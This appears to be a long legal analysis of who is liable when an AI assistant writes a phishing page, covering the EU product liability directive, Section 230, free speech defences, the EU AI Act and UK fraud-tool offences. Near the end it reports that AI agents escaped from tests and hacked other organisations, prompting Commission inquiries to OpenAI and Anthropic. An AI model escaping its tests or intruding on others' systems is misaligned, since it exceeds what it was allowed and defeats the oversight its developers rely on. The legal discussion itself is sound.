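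A separate presumption covers complicated technology. If Ana still faced excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, she would only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely, without explaining how the model works. This would help her show that a faulty filter let the novice's request through. It would probably help less against the provider's argument that the novice would have rented a phishing kit after a refusal, because that uncertainty concerns a person's choices rather than technology.

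The directive is more generous to victims than English negligence law when a criminal is involved. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A provider responsible for half of Ana's loss would owe her full compensation and would have to pursue the novice for a contribution. A court can still reduce the award if Ana's own fault contributed to the damage.

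### The loss that doesn't count

These advantages don't help Ana get her 10,000 back. Article 6 limits the right to compensation to three types of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A recital adds that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an AI agent that handles customers' money is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

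Ana might argue that her savings were property and that the fraud destroyed them. The argument is weak because the money still exists and somebody else has it. Accepting it would also leave the recital with almost no effect. Other consequences of the same fraud could be covered if she proved that a defect in the assistant caused them.

| Consequence of the fraud | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
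| Ana's transfer of 10,000 | No |
| The 2,000 that thieves spent on Ben's card | No |
| The copying of Ben's card details | No, because the data were neither destroyed nor corrupted |
| A psychological illness that a doctor diagnoses in Ana | Yes |
| Ana's shame and worry without such an illness | No |
| Family photos wiped by a malicious download | Yes, unless Ben can restore them for free |
| Work files wiped by the same download | No |
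| A phone that the download ruins | Yes, unless Ben uses it only for work |

Suppose Ana becomes seriously depressed after the fraud. She spends 1,500 on therapy and loses 3,000 in wages. The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health and all resulting material losses, so she could claim 4,500. National law would determine whether she could also claim for her suffering. She still couldn't add the 10,000, because her illness didn't cause that loss. The provider would probably argue that her depression was too remote a consequence of a web page, and a court would have to decide whether the defect had caused it.

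A claim for lost data would require a different kind of fraud, one that destroys or corrupts files. If the fake page persuaded Ben to download a "security app" that erased his family photos, he could claim the cost of recovering them. A claim over ransomware is less certain. The locked files are arguably corrupted, in which case he could claim the cost of restoring them, but the ransom itself looks more like an economic loss.

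Ben's bank can't use the directive to recover the 2,000 either, because only natural persons have claims of their own under it. A company that takes over a victim's claim, as an insurer often does, can sue in the victim's place, but it can recover no more than the victim could have claimed.

National parliaments can't add lost money to the directive's list of compensable harms, because the directive forbids member states from offering more or less protection within its scope. They can still allow compensation for financial loss under other laws, such as Germany's rule on joint wrongdoers, which continues to apply alongside the directive.

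### Are the member states ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several seem likely to be late. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry draft at that point. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill. Faegre Drinker's summer progress report, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, found that many states were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed.

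A delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, and a person generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. An Austrian whose photos vanished in January 2027 might have to rely on the old law, which doesn't list data as a separate kind of damage. Judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If that interpretation didn't cover the loss, the victim might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

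### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It could have been more useful to Ana. It would have left each country's fault-based claims in place and made them easier to prove when an AI system was involved. Because national law would have determined which losses count, the directive could have helped victims recover stolen money in countries whose laws allow compensation for it.

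Its main feature was a presumption of causation. Ana would first have to prove that the provider had breached a duty meant to protect people from her kind of loss. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the assistant's output, the court could presume that it had. For an assistant that EU law doesn't class as high-risk, she would also have to show that proving this influence herself would be excessively difficult.

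If the provider had carelessly let its phishing filter lapse, the presumption would have connected the lapse to the novice's page. Ana would still have had to prove that the page caused her loss, so the provider could argue that the novice would have used a kit instead. The proposal also wouldn't have created a duty of care where national law had none. It would have let victims seek evidence before suing, but only about high-risk systems. That category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would rarely include a general assistant writing web pages.

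In October 2026, Parliament argued about reviving the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right said the EU already had enough rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison explains why many people want AI companies to face strict liability, but it leaves out victims like Ana. An exploding charger damages property, which the existing directive already covers. A new law would help Ana only if it also covered lost money.

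### The UK

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the older European rules. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether that includes an online assistant. Ana's claim would fail even if an assistant counted as a product, because the Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, but not lost money. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive even though it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A fraud victim in Belfast could therefore gain a claim for wiped family photos that someone in Liverpool wouldn't have, but neither could use product liability to recover a fraudulent bank transfer.

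## Which defences could an AI provider raise?

Even if Ana could prove her claim, an AI provider in the United States could argue that it is immune from liability for content its users create, or that the Constitution protects what its assistant writes. It might also blame the AI, or argue that its terms of use forbid fraud. Federal immunity would help the provider most, because it could end most of Ana's case before anyone examined the novice's account. But the immunity covers only content that comes from someone else, and the assistant wrote the page.

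### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its main rule, quoted in Reason, stops courts from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a fraudster writes a Facebook post, the fraudster is its information content provider, and Meta normally isn't liable for the post's content. The words "in part" mean that a page can have two creators, so an AI provider can't win just by showing that the novice created some of it.

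Section 230's immunity is stronger than the EU's hosting exemption because a service keeps it even if it ignores a complaint, as an appeals court held in Zeran v. America Online (1997). If Section 230 covered AI assistants, a provider could leave the novice's account open after a bank reported it and still defeat what would otherwise be Ana's best claim.

Federal courts in California ask whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The appeals court refused immunity for those questions but granted it for a blank box where users could write anything.

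An AI provider would compare its assistant to the blank comments box on Roommates.com. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue similarly that an AI advertising tool's output depends on what the user asks for, and that the tool works the same way for honest and dishonest users. The weakness in this comparison is that Roommates.com's users wrote their own comments, whereas the novice typed a request and the assistant wrote the page.

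A ruling on fraudulent advertisements supports Ana. In Bouck v. Meta, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing Facebook and Instagram advertisements that falsely featured well-known people in finance. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, one of which writes text and images with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the judge's main example. A Reuters journalist had asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", and it added an unrequested line about escaping the paycheck-to-paycheck life. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the scammers had inspired such language, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

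On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, not that its AI had helped write them (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

Under this approach, the details of the novice's request matter. If the novice supplied the sentence "Your savings are in danger, move them today" and the assistant only arranged it on a page, the deceptive words came from the novice. If the novice asked for something that would make customers act quickly and the assistant wrote the warning, the provider's position is much closer to Meta's. The provider would still argue that the central lie, that the page belonged to the bank, was the novice's idea. This is reasonable, but a court following Bouck would probably reject the argument at an early stage, because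 the assistant turned the idea into the text that deceived Ana.

Bouck is weak authority, though. It was decided by one trial judge, who assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and other judges don't have to follow it. In June the same judge dismissed the case because a federal statute bars most state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. That wouldn't affect Ana, who wasn't buying shares. In the earlier ruling, he had let the negligence claim continue even though the investors had lost only money, which would help her in California. But The Volokh Conspiracy questions that part of the ruling, because California's highest court applied the economic loss rule to strangers in 2019.

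No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* described the treatment of new generative AI products as an issue courts had yet to address. Garcia didn't settle the point because Character Technologies never raised Section 230, according to Fortune (2025). Plaintiffs in a suit over the Florida State University shooting argue that OpenAI has no immunity because it creates its chatbot's responses, as Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, also thinks it doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Reason, but his opinion doesn't bind courts.

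AI companies could also argue that a chatbot merely "remixes" other people's information. The Daily Journal argues that this defence should fail when the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. The defence is a little stronger for a phishing page than for an invented scandal, because the logo and layout came from the bank's real site, but the bank never wrote a page telling Ana to move her savings.

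Ana might avoid Section 230 by suing over the assistant's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of boys killed in a speeding car blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let them sue because their claim was about Snap's product, not something a user had published. Plaintiffs in early generative AI cases have made similar design claims, and courts have often allowed them without discussing Section 230, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But product liability rarely covers lost money, which would still be a problem for Ana.

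Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case cheaply. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against a trial judge's refusal to grant it immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to*, criticises the decision because services will have to fight long, expensive cases before they can get such rulings reviewed. An AI provider that loses the argument early may now prefer to settle, even if it expects to win on appeal.

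### Free speech

The First Amendment can limit awards of damages as well as criminal laws, and it sometimes protects computer code. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online, and an appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, the government could restrict a form that sends stolen passwords to a thief without restricting anyone's ideas about programming.

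Whether a model's output counts as speech is less certain. The judge in Garcia was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Eric Goldman's blog, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The article contrasts Garcia with Walters v. OpenAI, in which ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The judge in Walters applied ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional protection for statements about public figures, and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

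A provider's best free-speech argument would be that a broad duty to prevent phishing could make providers refuse honest requests too, so users would lose lawful material because of a few criminals. AEI, a think tank, points out in discussing Garcia that American courts have often dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over what audiences did with the companies' work.

But the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. In Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates (2003), the Supreme Court let a state sue fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would reach veterans. The novice's page is an even clearer case, since the only purpose of its false statements is to get people's money. The novice would therefore have no free-speech defence.

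The provider's position is harder to judge because the assistant didn't deceive the novice, who knew the page was fake. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a reader had followed a publisher's manual for contract killers and murdered three people. An appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended to help murderers. A provider that knowingly helped a phisher could expect little First Amendment protection, while a careless one would have a better argument, at least against a claim based on the words of the page.

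A court may rule on OpenAI's free-speech defence in the university shooting cases, where one victim's widow is contesting it, Law360 reports. Even if OpenAI wins, Ana could argue that her case is different. A company spokesman described ChatGPT's answers as "factual responses", according to PBS, but a page that falsely claims to come from a bank is not factual.

### "The AI did it"

A provider might argue that nobody at the company chose to write the page, and that its model acted unpredictably on its own. Air Canada similarly suggested in the Moffatt case that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

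California has barred by statute the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. AB 316 would cover both a model's developer and a site builder that runs on another company's model.

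The law gives Ana no new claim, and the provider can still make its better arguments, using evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, it could argue that the novice was at fault, or that Ana would have lost her money to a rented phishing kit anyway.

The exception for foreseeability could revive part of the old defence. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that lawmakers were worried about AI systems behaving in ways their developers couldn't foresee. Suppose the novice asked for a plain login page and the assistant added a box for one-time codes unasked. The provider couldn't argue that the AI alone was responsible for the box, but it could still offer evidence that it had no reason to expect it. Courts will have to decide when the second argument merely restates the first. The issue shouldn't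 arise often with phishing, since it is hard to call a page unforeseeable when the user asked for it.

AB 316 also doesn't clearly prevent a provider from arguing that none of its employees knew about the novice, because that argument denies the knowledge Ana has to prove and doesn't claim that the AI caused her loss. Judge Seeborg rejected a related argument in Bouck. Meta said it didn't know what the advertisements contained because it relied heavily on automated review. He replied that a company that gives the job to software "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on". He thought Meta might even have acquired knowledge when the scammers asked its AI tool for the advertisements.

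If other courts agreed, Ana could argue that the provider knew about the fraud as soon as its assistant read the novice's request. But the judge relied on how absurd the advertisements were, with a famous analyst apparently offering huge daily returns for nothing. A bank login page, by contrast, looks ordinary. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, also objects that the ruling really makes Meta liable for general knowledge of fraud, and penalises it for having automated review instead of none.

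In a product liability case, a provider that blames its AI could even help the claimant, because saying the assistant did something nobody wanted comes close to admitting a defect.

### Terms of use

AI providers' terms commonly forbid fraud and limit the company's liability. OpenAI relied on its terms in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product, among other things, according to PC Gamer. It also cited a limitation of liability clause, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

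The novice accepted the provider's terms, but Ana didn't, and the Supreme Court observed in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002) that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". If the terms cap the provider's liability at $100, the cap limits a claim by the novice but not Ana's claim for $10,000. The terms may also require the novice to reimburse the provider for claims like hers, but that promise is worth little if the novice has disappeared or spent the money.

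If Ana has her own account with the same provider, the provider could argue that she accepted the cap or agreed to private arbitration. Disney argued for arbitration in 2024 against a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant in one of its resorts, because he had once signed up for its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. Ana could reply that her claim has nothing to do with her account, since she would have lost the same money without one. A bank that buys AI services from the provider has more reason to check its contract, because a negotiated cap may cover a wider range of disputes.

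Ana can't treat the ban on fraud as a promise to protect her either. In Bouck, the investors argued that Meta had broken its own terms by letting scams through. The judge held that the terms imposed a duty on users and didn't commit Meta to any particular action.

The ban is still useful evidence for both sides. It helps the provider show that it never encouraged phishing, especially if the provider closes violators' accounts. An unenforced ban is poor evidence of reasonable care, because terms of use alone won't deter a fraudster. The ban also helps Ana show that the provider foresaw phishing, as the German experts noted about bans on other crimes. OpenAI's filing in the Raine case described Raine's use as "unforeseeable", which is hard to argue when the company's rules expressly forbade it.

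### What each defence would defeat

Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law or federal criminal law. If it covered AI assistants, the bank could still sue over its copied logo, but Ana would lose most of her claims over the stolen savings.

| Defence, if it succeeded | Claims it would defeat | Claims that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Ana's aiding, negligence and product claims, as far as they concern the page's content | The bank's copyright and federal trademark claims, and possibly Ana's claims about the assistant's design |
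| Free speech | Negligence and product claims based on the page's words | Claims that the provider knowingly and intentionally helped the fraud, and most trademark and copyright claims |
| "The AI did it" | Aiding and negligence claims, outside California | Strict product liability, and every claim in California |
| Terms of use | A user's claim, or the part of it above the cap | All of Ana's claims, unless she has an agreement of her own that covers them |

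## What does the EU AI Act require, and can a victim rely on it?

Section 230 and the First Amendment don't protect an AI provider from European regulators. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of the most advanced models to look for and reduce serious risks, though these probably don't include ordinary phishing. The Act doesn't give fraud victims a right to compensation, so Ana can use it only to support a claim under national law. Her most promising argument relies on a German rule about protective statutes, which no court seems to have applied to an AI provider.

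### What every model provider must do

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that companies build on those models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models. The model rules start at a fairly low threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

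The provider of such a model has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two. None of these duties requires the provider to stop a user from committing fraud.

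The information for other companies could still matter to Ana. Suppose a company runs its AI site builder on someone else's model, and the documentation shows that the model rarely refuses to copy a bank's page. The company would then struggle to argue that it had no reason to add its own filter.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act places more duties on models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The models behind the leading assistants very probably qualify.

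artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists what their providers must do:

1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from it.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

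The cybersecurity duty protects the provider's model and does not extend to the bank accounts of phishing victims. The reporting duty is more relevant, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and "serious harm to property". Ana could argue that losing 10,000 is serious harm to her property, though the provider would answer that nothing she owned was damaged. A campaign with thousands of victims would be more likely to count as a serious incident.

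### Is mass fraud a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market" because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

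Mass fraud can meet most of this definition. The FBI linked Outsider to losses in 55 countries, and a campaign of that size aimed at Europe could plausibly affect the EU market. One of the Act's recitals gives harm to economic security and the spread of illegal or false content as examples of systemic risk, and a fake bank page is both illegal and false.

To fit the definition, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. The risk of a login page written on request probably doesn't fit, because people made phishing pages by hand long before AI assistants existed, and a much weaker model can write the novice's page. The Commission would have a better argument about fraud that only an advanced model could run, which probably does fit. Such a model might research thousands of people, write to each in their own language, answer their questions and build a separate page for each one.

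A risk could also stop meeting the definition as the technology spreads. Once smaller models can run the same campaign, a provider can argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even if the number of victims has grown.

If fraud does count, Ana's loss still won't prove that the provider broke the law. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce the risk, and even good safeguards will miss some phishers.

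### What the Code of Practice says about fraud

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with these duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

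Consumer fraud isn't one of the four risks the Code lists, though two come close. The Code describes the cyber risk in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so a simple fake page would seldom qualify by itself. It describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through deception among other means. An AI that deceives thousands of people into handing over their savings might fit that description, but a request for one web page hardly does.

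Signatories also have to look for risks the Code doesn't name. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the provider to start by listing risks that could come from the model and be systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types of risk the provider must consider, including those to public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. If it decides that fraud is one, it must describe how the fraud might happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

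The provider therefore makes the first decision about whether fraud belongs on the list, and it writes the criteria for an acceptable risk. It might conclude that the risk of ordinary phishing is acceptable because a stricter filter would block too many honest businesses. The AI Office has some influence, because signatories must take account of relevant information it sends them or publishes. If the Office warned providers about AI-written phishing, a provider that still left fraud off its list would need a good explanation. The Commission could reject that explanation, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

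Incident reports under the Code are unlikely to help Ana directly. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reports go to the AI Office, not to victims or their banks. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

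### Rules for particular uses of AI

The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Whether a system is high-risk generally depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a coding assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because the novice misuses it. The credit-scoring rule exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud filter can also fall outside these requirements.

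Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The first duty makes no difference in the basic case, because the novice knows that the assistant is an AI and Ana never talks to one. It would matter if the novice added a chatbot that posed as the bank's staff, though a fraudster would try to remove the notice that it is an AI.

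It is less clear whether the code of a web page counts as text that needs a mark. Ana wouldn't see such a mark, and the novice could probably delete it. But if it survived and identified the provider, it would help her bank find out which assistant wrote the page.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, if this is likely to cause significant harm. According to a recital, this includes harm to financial interests, so the rule comes closest to covering Ana's loss. But a fixed web page deceived her, not an AI system. The ban would apply more naturally if the novice had set up an AI agent that persuaded her in a chat to move her savings.

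Even then, the novice would be the one using the system to deceive. The provider would break the ban only if the system it put on the market used such techniques itself. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission does expect providers of general-purpose systems to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse of this kind.

### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the subject of Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The main dates are now as follows:

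| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks if the system was already on the market |
| Two new bans, on AI that generates sexual content without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
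| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans show that EU lawmakers are willing to single out a particular misuse of AI, but they didn't add one for fraud.

The amendments also changed who supervises assistants. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company developed both the system and its model. That covers Gemini and ChatGPT. A site builder that runs on another company's model generally answers to a national authority, which may not be ready. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

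### Fines and action so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, examine their models, require them to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

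Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a general-purpose AI provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. Fines for breaking one of the Article 5 bans can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million.

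The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. Its resources are also modest for the task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though a spokesperson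 said it had so far only requested information. The Commission has apparently not fined any model provider yet.

Those incidents were unrelated to consumer fraud, but the requests have some relevance to fraud victims because they also covered "monitoring how models are used", which largely determines whether a provider notices a phisher. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) takes that quote from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen from Euronews.

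Ana can file a complaint under Article 85, as any person or company can, and the AI Office now has an online tool for it. Her complaint might contribute to an investigation, but the Commission can't order the provider to refund her, and any fine would normally go to the EU budget.

### No right to damages

Some other EU laws let people claim compensation from a company that breaks them. The General Data Protection Regulation does this for misuse of personal data, and the DSA for users of online services. The AI Act has no equivalent, though one of its recitals says that existing rights to compensation remain unaffected. The Act therefore gives Ana no claim for damages, but she keeps any she has under other laws.

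A lawyer could ask the Court of Justice to create such a claim. In Courage v Crehan (2001), the court held that people must be able to claim damages for breaches of EU competition law, although the treaty didn't say so. In Muñoz (2002), it held that a fruit trader could sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on labelling grapes. Extending these decisions to the AI Act would be a big step, because the Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability and then withdrew it.

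The Act is on the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, so an organisation could ask a court to stop a breach that harms many consumers. It can also seek compensation for them, but only if EU or national law already entitles them to it. A group of 5,000 people in Ana's position could share the legal costs, but they would still need a rule that makes the provider pay.

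### The German route

Germany may have such a rule. Its ordinary negligence law protects interests such as health and property, but doesn't cover purely financial losses like Ana's missing 10,000. But under Section 823(2) of the Civil Code, someone who carelessly breaks a statute meant to protect other people must compensate them, and this can include purely financial loss. Ana would have to show that the statute protects individuals like her, not just the public as a whole, against the kind of loss she suffered. She would also have to prove that the breach caused it.

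The lawsuits over diesel emissions show that an EU regulation can qualify even if it doesn't mention damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that the EU's vehicle approval rules didn't protect buyers' financial interests, but in March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that they do protect individual buyers. Three months later the German court changed its position and allowed buyers of cars with illegal emissions software to claim between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

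Those buyers had a closer connection to the manufacturer than Ana has to the AI provider, because each car came with a certificate of compliance with EU rules. An earlier case, Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), is less encouraging for her. A woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice agreed that the rules aimed to protect patients, but held that this didn't automatically make the certifier liable to them.

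Article 55 looks like a weak basis for Ana's claim, because it concerns risks "at Union level" and makes the provider answer to the Commission. The ban on manipulative AI is a better basis, since it protects individuals from harmful decisions, including financial ones, but the provider of a general assistant is less likely to have broken it than Article 55. Section 823(2) is well established, but its application to either rule is only arguable.

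### A breach as evidence of carelessness

Courts can generally treat a breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness. If a provider had promised in its own safety framework to test for phishing but never did, Ana could use that against it. A provider that followed the Code would have a reasonable defence, though not a conclusive one. In countries that restrict claims for pure economic loss, evidence of carelessness helps Ana only if she first shows that the provider owed her a duty covering that loss.

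France may be a better place for Ana to make this argument. French law treats the breach of a legal duty as fault, and it generally allows compensation for purely financial loss if the loss is certain and results directly from the fault. French courts can also compensate a lost chance. If a refusal would have had a 40% chance of stopping the novice, Ana might be able to claim 4,000. These principles are settled, but using them against an AI provider for a breach of Article 55 would be new. The provider would also argue that the novice's crime was the direct cause of the loss.

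Ana would need evidence of the breach, but much of it would be confidential because the Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other information it collects from providers. She would probably have to ask a court to order the provider to produce its test results. A Commission decision that the provider had neglected the risk of fraud would be powerful evidence. Unlike EU competition law, however, the Act doesn't expressly make such a decision binding on national courts.

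### The link to product liability

The product liability directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, so a breach of the Act might also trigger that presumption. Courts haven't settled whether Article 55 is such a rule. Even if it is, the presumption wouldn't help Ana, because the directive excludes her kind of loss.

The argument is more useful to Ben if a fake security app wipes his family photos. An advanced assistant might have written the app, and its provider might never have tested whether the model would write destructive software. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks named in the Code, so Ben could argue that Article 55 was meant to prevent this kind of damage. The provider would answer that the article is about large-scale attacks, not the loss of one person's photos.

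## When does an open-source author answer for a fraud?

Suppose the assistant built the novice's page partly from two open-source libraries, one that fits a page to a phone screen and one that checks whether a visitor has typed a plausible card number. Neither author has committed a crime, and neither is likely to owe Ana or Ben anything. An author risks liability mainly by making something for fraud or by helping people they know are fraudsters.

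But people publish very different things as open source. Someone can put a phishing kit online under the same free licence as a layout library. Security testers publish tools such as Gophish, which companies use to send their own staff fake phishing emails and see who clicks. And the developer of an open-weight model releases a system that can write a library, a test email or a phishing page on request.

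### The offences of making and supplying fraud tools

Two offences in the UK Parliament's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) cover fraud tools in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 6 makes it a crime to possess any article "for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The section doesn't mention a state of mind, but courts require an intention that somebody will use the article for fraud. Solicitors Journal points out that this can be someone other than the owner. So the novice commits an offence by possessing the card-checking library, but its author doesn't, because only the novice intends it to be used for fraud.

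Section 7 matters more to authors, because it covers making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, including a program or data. The prosecution must prove that the author either knew the article was designed or adapted for fraud, or intended people to use it for fraud. The official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of a device that makes an electricity meter malfunction and hide how much power a customer has used. The two libraries aren't designed for anything like that, so only intention could make their authors guilty. A friend who sent the novice the layout library to help with the phishing page would have that intention and be guilty, even though the library is harmless.

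The EU rule is narrower. Under Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2019/713*, member states must punish people who make or distribute tools "primarily designed or specifically adapted" for certain payment crimes, at least when they intend the tools to be used that way. According to one recital, this wording is meant to exclude tools made for legitimate purposes, even if criminals could use them. Another recital lets courts infer intention from the facts, so an author can't escape liability for a card-stealing kit just by labelling it "for education only".

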